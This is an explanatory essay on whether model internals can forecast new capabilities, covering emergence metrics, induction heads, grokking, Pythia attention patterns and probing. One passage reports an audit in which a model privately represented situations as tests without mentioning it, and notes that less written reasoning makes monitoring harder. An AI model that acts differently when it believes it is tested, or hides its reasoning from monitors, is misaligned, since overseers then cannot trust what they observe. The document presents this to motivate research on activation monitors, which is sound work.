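# Predicting new capabilities and the effects of interventions from a model's internals

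## What does it mean to predict behaviour from a model's internals?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognisers and most other modern AI systems. Most of its results are explanations, such as that one part of a network detects car wheels or that another copies a name from earlier in a text. Using the same knowledge to make predictions is harder. Researchers who understand a model's internals (its weights, its activations and the mechanisms they form) might be able to predict which abilities the model will gain with more training, or how its behaviour will change if somebody alters it.

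Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that developers and users kept discovering new and sometimes harmful capabilities in models years after their training had ended. They suggested that reverse-engineering models might even help people anticipate safety problems in systems not yet built. testingthewaters (2026) returns to that passage in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* to ask what interpretability research is for.

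### How a transformer works and learns

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It turns each token of the text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a block of units called neurons. The attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head calculates how relevant every earlier token is and adds in a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The neurons process each position separately. The vectors that the model computes at each layer and token are its activations, and they differ with every input. The weights are the numbers that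 determine how each layer computes these vectors, and they don't change after training ends.

Training begins with random weights. A program feeds the model text, checks the probability it gave to the token that came next, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. The loss measures the model's error. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. After many repetitions, the loss is low and the model writes fluent prose. Developers don't specify which mechanisms form along the way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that they need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do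 not understand what it produces.

During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which researchers can later search for the moment when something changed. Each run also has a seed, the number that fixes its random choices. Two runs with the same settings but different seeds can end up with different internals.

### Reading a model and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a network with only three neurons, whose average activation on texts about cats is [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The probe treats this average as a direction, and scores a new text by multiplying its activation by that direction entry by entry and adding up the products. An activation of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] scores 0.67, which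 suggests the text is about cats, while [0.1, 0.9, 0] scores only 0.08. A probe that works well shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, since probes, as Sharkey and colleagues warn, pick up correlations and not causes.

Patching is the usual way to find which parts of a model's internal state cause its behaviour. Researchers run the model on two inputs, such as a question about the capital of France and one about the capital of Italy, and copy part of the internal state from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied part carries the information about the country.

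Three other techniques deliberately change a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Model editing changes selected weights directly, without further training, usually to alter one fact or behaviour. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. All three can have unintended effects, and much of the interest in prediction comes from wanting to know about those effects before making the change.

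### Emergent capabilities and the argument over the metric

People also want to know in advance what a model will become able to do. The difficult cases are emergent capabilities, which are nearly absent in smaller models, or earlier in training, and then appear over a short range of scale or training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made the idea prominent with a definition based on scale alone. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it simply by extending the curve of the smaller models' scores.

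"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected dozens of examples of abilities that appeared only in larger models, using models that are now long obsolete. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 on a test of short sums stayed close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, in a version with 13 billion parameters (weights). Google's LaMDA made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of around 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, and models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. Size was not the only factor. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3 did not at more than twice that size, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

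In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how the results were scored. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that all-or-nothing metrics can turn a smooth improvement into a step, and reports that they found mostly smooth curves when they replotted the results with continuous metrics.

If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, a scorer who accepts only a perfect answer will pass it with probability p¹⁰.

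| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.01 |

(The loss column assumes that accuracy per token equals the probability given to the right token.) One more percentage point of accuracy per token adds about 0.02 points to the score near p = 0.5, but more than six points near p = 0.95. A model that improves steadily will therefore score near zero for a long time and then appear to learn the task suddenly. Real errors tend to cluster in the same answers, which makes the curve less steep, but the distortion remains. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring of long answers can make gradual gains look like emergence.

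They also thought the explanation was incomplete, because they found jumps on classification tasks, which have no long answer in which errors can accumulate. But multiple-choice accuracy still scores each question as simply right or wrong, so it could hide a gradual rise in the probability of the right option. Du and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, using two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. At intermediate checkpoints, they measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the truth. All three began to improve only once the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain threshold, so on these benchmarks the threshold remained even with smoother metrics.

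Some abilities are also impossible for a model with too few layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, and presents this as a strong counterargument to the "mirage" view. It is a good existence proof, but it leaves open how many of the jumps in real language models are due to a minimum depth.

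Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. If it means unpredictable, an ability stops being emergent once a metric makes its curve predictable, which is how *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reads Schaeffer and colleagues. If it means absent at one model size and present at another, the choice of metric matters less. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability that jumps on one metric and climbs steadily on another should still count as emergent.

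A smooth performance curve is not enough to forecast when a capability will appear. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on six of their emergent tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were near chance, but this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise. Forecasting when a model will get ten tokens right still requires knowing how its per-token performance will change, and the curve alone doesn't show what is developing inside the model to cause that change. Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some discontinuities might be genuine, and encouraged researchers to examine internal representations to find out.

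### Explanation, detection and forecast

Research on a model's internals can explain a change in behaviour after it happens, detect it while it is happening, or forecast it beforehand, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. Researchers explained a change when they found that a small transformer had learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that Sharkey and colleagues note people understood only in retrospect. A probe that gives a warning while a model is misbehaving is an example of detection. A forecast's lead time is the interval between the forecast and the change.

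A sensible explanation of why a model fails at a task can still lead to a poor forecast of what later models will do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues recount that PaLM later beat chance when Google scaled it to 540 billion parameters, without any such redesign.

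In a fair test of a forecast, the forecaster states in advance which ability or side effect to expect, on what measure, and by when. This matters because a training run offers thousands of internal quantities to plot, and some of them will have moved shortly before an ability appeared just by chance. The test also needs cases that weren't used to develop the method, such as new seeds, new datasets or, better, a different model, because a threshold tuned on five runs will fit those runs even if it fails on others.

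A test of a prediction method must also include cases where the predicted change doesn't occur. Suppose researchers train 100 models and 20 of them gain some ability. An internal signal rises beforehand in all 20, but the same rise occurs in 40 of the other 80. Those 40 are false alarms, and they outnumber the correct forecasts two to one. A study that looks only at the 20 successful runs cannot discover this. Similarly, a method that predicts harm from every fine-tuning dataset will identify all the harmful ones, so the test needs harmless datasets too.

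Last, the forecast has to beat a method that ignores internals. If an ability always appears at about the same point in training, the number of training steps is enough to predict it. The loss curve, a smaller model or a careful reading of the fine-tuning data may predict as well as any measurement of activations, and cost less. Researchers have learned to take this comparison seriously. Astral Codex Ten recounts that researchers spent 2023 and 2024 building elaborate maps of the concepts inside language models, then found that the maps generally failed to outperform simpler methods on practical tasks such as lie detection.

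### What interpretability researchers are aiming for

*Open Problems*, a review with 29 authors from AI companies, universities and non-profit groups, defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Sharkey and colleagues' goals for the field include predicting how models will act in new situations and when a model might learn specific abilities. In January 2025, they judged that the field still needed to make considerable progress on most of its goals.

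The usual plan for getting there was to divide the whole network into components, describe what each one does, and check the descriptions. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have since moved away from that plan. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could attack directly and measure progress on. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully, but over the previous year it had come to favour work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

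Part of the reason is that a model's written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. People can catch less by reading a model's output when it writes less down, so the team considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect the activations directly.

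*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that puts activations into words. One language model turns an activation into a description, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and the two train together until the rebuilt activation is close to the original. An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release used the method and found cases where the model represented the situation as a test without mentioning it. Detecting such cases is useful, but forecasting is also a goal, and Lindsey lists anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment among the present-day needs that interpretability should serve.

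Some researchers still pursue the fuller account. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are far easier to interpret than the field had come to believe. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, the startup Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron) have one main function, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cautions that a neuron that responds to pointed objects might do something quite different when it fires together with another. If so, the behaviour of the whole model could still be hard to predict even with a nearly complete list of what its neurons do.

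## What changes inside a model when a capability appears?

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) treats the induction head as the standard example of a mechanism that researchers have both reverse-engineered and watched form during training. It is also a good place to start because it is small enough to follow by hand.

### The induction circuit, step by step

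Given the four tokens "Mrs", "Potter", "met", "Mrs", a model can predict that "Potter" comes next because it followed the first "Mrs". Two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction together.

Every attention head calculates a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each earlier position. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key and gives most of its attention to the positions with the highest results, a process that happens twice in the induction circuit.

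1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity. At "Potter", it adds the information that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Mrs" represents the current token. Its keys represent what the previous-token head wrote at each position. The query for "Mrs" therefore matches the key at "Potter", and the head attends there.
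3. The induction head copies the identity of the token it attends to, which raises the probability of "Potter" as the next token.

Without the previous-token head, the vector at "Potter" would contain no information about the word before it, and the induction head would have nothing to match. The previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head, so an ordinary transformer with a single layer can't form the circuit.

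The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used this to define induction heads by their behaviour. They gave models repeated sequences of random tokens, which knowledge of ordinary text does not help predict. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised that following token's probability.

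### Abrupt formation and in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic tracked induction heads through the training of 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They suspected that these heads caused most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. They measured in-context learning as the difference between the loss at the 50th token of a text and the loss at the 500th.

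Early in training, this difference was below 0.15. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start. Induction heads appeared in the same window, which for the large models was 1–2% of the way through training. Neither change happened in the one-layer model.

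The models' mistakes also fit the explanation. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, they got better at completing "Dursleys" where the name had appeared earlier, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

All of this is correlational, and two experiments went further. In the first, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key became a mixture of the keys at two neighbouring positions:

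new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The model learns s, a value between 0 and 1. This change gives every head information about the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models should now show the jump, and they did. Two-layer models showed it earlier than before.

The second experiment removed attention heads one at a time from small models. In models made only of attention heads, almost all the in-context learning disappeared with the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues didn't repeat this on their full-scale models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

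| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, another explanation remains possible. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the window might be when a model first learns to combine layers, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form at once. They also had only about 15 checkpoints per large model, so two changes that happened at different times could easily seem simultaneous.

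Later experiments strengthened the causal case in small models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same match between a sudden fall in loss and the formation of induction circuits. Cutting the first layer's heads off from the trained model's output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so the second layer's induction heads were producing the correct answers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced the problem to a model with 19 adjustable quantities, three of which form an induction head and account for the drop in loss. When only those three could change, the induction head still formed, slightly sooner.

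### Why the parts arrive together

Training changes weights gradually, yet a mechanism can appear suddenly. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) offers an explanation, which it labels as speculation. An induction head copies by reading the output of a previous-token head, so neither head is useful for copying without the other. Training therefore does little to improve either at first. But random initial weights make some head attend slightly to the previous token, which makes a crude induction head slightly useful. Each improvement in one head then increases the benefit of improving the other, so learning speeds up.

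*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a task that can be analyzed mathematically. The network receives a string of bits and must report the parity of a few chosen positions, meaning whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s, without being given the relevant positions. With 50 bits and three relevant positions, there are 19,600 possible sets, and a guess that gets two of the three positions right does no better than chance. Most networks stayed at chance for a long time and then quickly learned the task.

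Barak and colleagues proved that, for certain networks, the first training signal already differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant positions. Training then amplifies the difference. Although the network appears to search at random until it gets lucky, a random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of a million trials did. The timing also depended heavily on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

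Their clearest example is an idealised network. It divides the bits into groups with one relevant bit in each, calculates a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the sums together. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights, while the irrelevant weights stay where they are. With three groups and all weights starting at 1, a relevant weight w follows

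dw/dt = w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t),

where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 when learning is complete. For groups of 100 bits, the equations give approximately these values:

| Training time elapsed | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 80% | 5 | 53% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |
| 99% | 100 | 100% |

The weight grows throughout, but accuracy barely moves until the weight is large enough to stand out from the 99 irrelevant ones in its group. In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This measure rose gradually during the plateau. It also distinguished these runs from runs on pure noise, where there was nothing to learn, which is a useful check against false alarms.

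### Grokking

Hidden progress also occurs in a network that seems to have finished learning. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on some of the entries in tables of arithmetic and similar operations, and tested them on the rest. On division modulo 97, a network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalising to new examples until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to master them. Power and colleagues called this late, sudden generalisation grokking.

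Nanda and colleagues looked for what happens in the meantime. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and worked out the finished network's method from its weights. Adding on a clock face means turning the hand by one angle and then another, and the network does something similar. It represents each number as an angle by means of sines and cosines, combines the two angles with the standard trigonometric identities, and gives each possible answer c a score made of terms of the form

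cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Each term is largest when c is the correct sum. The network adds up the terms for five values of k, called its key frequencies, so the waves reinforce each other at the correct sum and tend to cancel elsewhere. Removing any of the five seriously harmed the network's performance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

This understanding gave Nanda and colleagues two measurements to make at every stage of training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the network's output and measured how well it then did. For the excluded loss, they removed those five and measured performance on the training examples, which shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers. The run fell into three phases:

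| Phase | Epochs (passes through the data) | Loss on new examples | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network had built its general method well before its test performance improved, but memorised answers were still interfering with the output. Weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights, favours the general method because that method does the same job with smaller weights, and the memorised answers eventually disappeared.

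For about 8,000 epochs, the internals contained evidence of an ability that the test results didn't show. But Nanda and colleagues could only measure it because they had already reverse-engineered the finished network. Calculating the restricted loss at epoch 5,000 requires the key frequencies, which they identified from the network at the end of training. Restricted loss is also specific to the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that it works poorly even for modular subtraction, where the network also depends on frequencies that don't count as key ones.

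Barak and colleagues needed less hindsight, since anyone can calculate the largest weight change without knowing which bits matter. Still, they chose that quantity based on their theory of the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the sudden improvement will come.

Power and colleagues found that, on one of their tasks, when the training set contained 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. The size of the dataset alone therefore gives a rough forecast of that time.

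### Attention patterns in the Pythia models

These experiments used toy tasks or one general measure of in-context learning. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined several distinct abilities in real but small language models. The models came from Pythia, an open family with 154 published checkpoints per training run. They covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size.

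They gave the models four tasks:

- repeating a string of tokens
- completing a word that had occurred earlier in the text
- continuing a numbered list
- working out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something (known as indirect object identification)

Baherwani and colleagues counted a capability as present once the right token became the model's most likely output. They searched each run's checkpoints for the first one where this happened.

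The same capability appeared at very different times in runs that differed only in their seed, and in some small models it never appeared. Larger models acquired it earlier on average and more reliably. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned to repeat the string, though indirect object identification was often missing from most seeds at around 124 million. (Other researchers have found similar variation between seeds on standard benchmarks.)

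The change was also abrupt. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Baherwani and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that all-or-nothing metrics create emergence, because probability is continuous. It is good evidence, but early progress can still be hard to see on a plot of probability. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 looks flat, although it cuts the loss in half.

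To find the cause of the jump, they compared the first checkpoint that had the capability with the one just before it. They took the attention pattern of a single head in the later checkpoint, meaning the weights that determine how much it attends to each position. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same text with that pattern in place of its own, and recorded how much the probability of the right token rose. After doing this for every head, they ranked the heads by their effect and patched up to 16 of the best together. (They first excluded heads that were merely learning to attend more to the first token, a common pattern that is hard to interpret.)

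Patching brought out the capability in the earlier checkpoint and recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The effect grew as more heads were patched. On the string task, two of the heads had changed from attending almost evenly to showing clear previous-token and copying patterns, similar to the two parts of an induction circuit. Everything else in the patched model came from the earlier checkpoint, including the information the heads move from the positions they attend to. So the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed, but its heads didn't attend to the right positions.

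There are two reasons for caution. Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads because they raised the probability of the right answer on that same example, so we should expect some success. Also, a head in a late layer calculates its attention pattern from the output of all the layers below it. Copying its pattern therefore also brings in the effects of any changes in those layers, where the original obstacle might have been.

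The heads seem to matter for the task, not just for the example. When Baherwani and colleagues repeated the analysis on different strings in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of important heads shared 23% of their members on average, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads. But the overlap ranged from 7% to 46% across runs, and the capability appeared at different times for different strings.

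### What makes an attention pattern hard to learn

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built a task that has one. The model sees 16 random bits and must produce 16 more, each the parity of a fixed set of three input bits. The task repeats the problem that Barak and colleagues studied 16 times. The correct pattern for each output is to attend to its three input bits.

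A one-layer transformer trained to calculate the parity of certain input bits for each output learned the outputs in sudden jumps, whose order and timing depended on the seed. At one jump, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus, between them, on the bits for one output. When Baherwani and colleagues added a bias that steered attention towards the correct bits, the plateaus between jumps disappeared. With eight relevant bits per output, the ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps, but the biased model learned the task in under 1,000 because calculating the parity was easy once it attended to the correct bits.

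They then varied the number of input bits and how many of them mattered. With eight input bits, the model could learn any version. With 16, it had the most trouble when about half the bits mattered, and with 32 it rarely learned the task unless only one bit or all of them mattered. The difficulty roughly follows the number of possible patterns. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and only one way to choose all 16. The sparsest patterns were therefore not the hardest in this task, despite the paper's title.

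A second task isolated the effect of context length. The model had to predict how a row of coloured cells would develop, where each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The pattern is equally simple in short and long rows, but longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the model learned nothing in 10,000 training steps. With a bias towards the relevant cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every row length.

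Models with more attention heads did better on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so more heads give the model more chances to find one. This would also help explain why larger models acquire capabilities sooner. It doesn't fit easily with what Barak and colleagues found on parity. There, widening the network eventually stopped speeding up learning, because training was amplifying one signal rather than running many separate searches. The networks were different enough that both explanations could be right.

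Baherwani and colleagues caution that all their language models had fewer than a billion parameters and that the capabilities were simple. In both synthetic tasks, the correct attention pattern depends only on position. Patterns that depend on the text's content, such as an induction head's, might be learned differently.

### What it would take to foresee a capability

The patching experiment explains why a capability appeared in a particular run, but it can't be used to predict one, because the attention patterns it copies come from a checkpoint that already has the capability. A person who has only the earlier checkpoint doesn't know which patterns to copy or which heads to patch.

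A forecaster would have to choose a signal beforehand. For string repetition, the signal could be a score for how strongly any head attends to the previous token. The small Pythia models would make a good test because some seeds learn the task and others never do. A useful score would separate the two groups by, say, step 20,000. Baherwani and colleagues instead started from the moment of emergence and looked back. They found the new patterns and the new capability between the same two checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart, so their comparison doesn't establish any lead time.

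Even when a signal rises early, a forecaster can't use it to predict when a capability will appear without knowing how the signal will develop. In the idealised parity network, w = 1/(1 − t), so 1/w falls in a straight line, from 0.5 halfway through training to 0.2 at the 80% mark. A forecaster can extend that line to zero to predict the moment of completion while accuracy is still only 53%. There is no such equation for the restricted loss or the attention patterns in Pythia. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measures the length of the plateau, defined as the training needed to reach a set level of performance, which such an equation would have to predict.

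The signal would also need to forecast better than a count of training tokens. That count would have worked quite well for Olsson and colleagues' models with more than one layer, which all formed induction heads at around the same number of tokens. But apart from the runs that varied the dataset, those models were trained on the same text in the same order. Internal measurements would be more valuable where the timing varies, as it does between Pythia seeds or when researchers change the training data or settings. Some researchers have since tried to forecast when induction heads form under such changes.

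For more complex abilities, choosing the signal may be the hardest part. Barak points out in *Emergent abilities and grokking* that for many real tasks, people may not know how to break the task into simpler, predictable parts until somebody has solved it.

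## Is a capability visible inside a model before the model can use it?

To forecast a capability, researchers have to choose an internal signal before they know the finished mechanism. A probe is an obvious candidate because it needs only labelled examples. Researchers can train a probe on the activations of a checkpoint that fails at a task, then test whether the probe gets the answers right. If it does, the checkpoint contains information that doesn't appear in its output, and the model may later gain the ability.

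### Two ways to read the same activation

A language model that reads "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is". To choose, it takes the activation h from its last layer and computes the dot product of h with a separate vector for every token in its vocabulary. These vectors form the unembedding matrix, or readout. The model prefers "are" to "is" when

h · (w_are − w_is) > 0.

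The activation can therefore affect this choice only along one direction, the difference between the two token vectors. A probe learns its own direction from the labels. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two directions can differ, because early in training the model is still learning its readout too.

Here is a simplified example with only two numbers per activation. A positive score means "are".

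| Subject | Activation | Probe, direction (1, 0) | Early readout, direction (0, 1) | Later readout, direction (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (1, 0.2) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Singular | (−1, 0.2) | −1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

With the early readout, the model answers "are" every time, so it gets half of a balanced test right, while the probe is always right. The later readout gets both answers right from the same activations.

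The early model in this example contains the subject's number but doesn't use it. A model may never use some of the information it contains. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained probes to recover properties that the model didn't need for its task.

### Checking that the probe isn't doing the work

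A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. Each activation in Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 entries, so a linear probe with 256 training examples can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Researchers therefore score probes on examples they held out, and compare the result with several controls:

| Control | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|
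| A probe on an untrained copy of the model | Random weights already preserve the information |
| A probe on a list of the prompt's tokens | Individual words give the answer away |
| A probe on random numbers instead of activations | The classifier is fitting noise |
| A probe trained on shuffled labels | The test has a flaw |
| Guessing by how common each answer is | The probe may only have learned which answers are common |

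A probe can find information in a model's activations before the model can use it to answer a question. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a large vector to its activations on one of them, and asked which sentence they had altered. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the model was right 11.1% of the time, no better than guessing, but a probe on its activations just before it answered identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time. The released base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time.

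A probe on the untrained network already scored 37.2%, because attention heads with random weights still carry traces of the altered sentence to later tokens. Training accounts only for the rise from 37.2% to 98.3%, so the result is weaker evidence than it first appears that the information is present long before the model can report it. The gap between probe and model also depended on which layer was altered. When Rubin and colleagues altered layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

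### Subject number in Pythia

He and colleagues ran most of these controls on Pythia. Their simplest test used 320 prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", made from 20 nouns in the singular and plural. They kept all prompts with the same noun in the same data split, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising nouns.

At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's 143,000 training steps, the probe identified whether the subject was singular or plural with 93% accuracy. The model's preference between "are" and "is" was right 50% of the time. A probe on an untrained copy of the model scored 60%, and probes on prompt tokens or random numbers scored near chance. By step 2000, both the probe and the model scored 100%.

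This gives very little warning as a forecast. The model's score had already risen by step 1000, the next checkpoint in this comparison, so the lead was less than 500 steps, about 0.3% of training. He and colleagues note that their checkpoints are too far apart to measure the lead more precisely.

They also tested whether the readout was limiting the model's performance, by decoding activations from one checkpoint with the readout from another. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1000 readout lowered the loss of Pythia-1B's step-256 activations by 1.50, so the typical correct token received about 4.5 times as much probability. For step-512 activations, the reduction was only 0.15. Most of the text was not in English, and on the English portion no readout swap lowered the loss by more than about 0.06.

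A slow readout doesn't fully explain the delay in subject number. Even the best readout from the other intermediate checkpoints did no better than chance on Pythia-6.9B's activations at step 512, so the activations probably also had to change before the model could use them.

A training experiment gives better evidence that the readout's learning speed matters. He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the normal value. They compared how well a probe and the model itself could predict how common the next token would be. The gap between the two closed by step 1024 in the normal and fast runs, but not until step 2048 in the slow one. The final losses were within 0.06 of each other. The experiment was small, with one run per setting, but it suggests that an ordinary training choice can change when an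 ability appears with little effect on the model's final performance.

On harder tasks, the model sometimes never caught up with the probe. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores were:

| Choice | Probe, untrained model | Probe, final model | Final model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb after "The keys to the cabinet" | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Verb after "The author that admires the senators" | 73% | 100% | 75% |
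| Who receives an object (two names) | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Which of two numbers is greater | 86% | 100% | 63% |
| Which of two numbers is smaller | 86% | 100% | 45% |

Pythia did not learn to compare numbers at any point in training, so the probe's success would have been a misleading sign that it soon would. The probe scored 86% even on the untrained model. Each number has its own token and recurs in different pairs, so the probe can learn a rough value for each number and do the comparison itself. The 92% for names calls for similar caution, although the model did learn that task.

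Probes can also fail to give any warning. When the model had to choose between words such as "himself" and "herself", the probe scored 63% at step 512 and 85% at step 2000. By then, the model was already answering 90% of the wider test set correctly.

### Eight tasks learned from scratch

Pythia's training data mixes many kinds of text, so it is hard to say when any one skill should appear. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting short sequences, comparing numbers, parity, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, and the models came in six sizes from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, giving 144 combinations of task, level and size. Billa counted a task as learned once accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three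 checkpoints, and 142 of the combinations did.

At the last checkpoint before each task was learned, probes could already extract much of the answer. These are the results for the smallest model at medium difficulty:

| Task | Model, whole answer correct | Probe, each token correct |
|---|---|---|
| Copy five tokens | 0% | 81% |
| Reverse five tokens | 2% | 83% |
| Parity of six bits | 49% | 87% |
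| Add two-digit numbers | 43% | 75% |
| Modular arithmetic | 46% | 79% |

The two columns measure different things, as Billa acknowledges. The model is scored on whole answers and the probe on individual tokens. A sum of two-digit numbers has two or three digits, so 75% accuracy per digit would make between 42% and 56% of whole answers correct if the errors were independent. The model's own 43% falls in that range, so the addition result might not involve any hidden knowledge.

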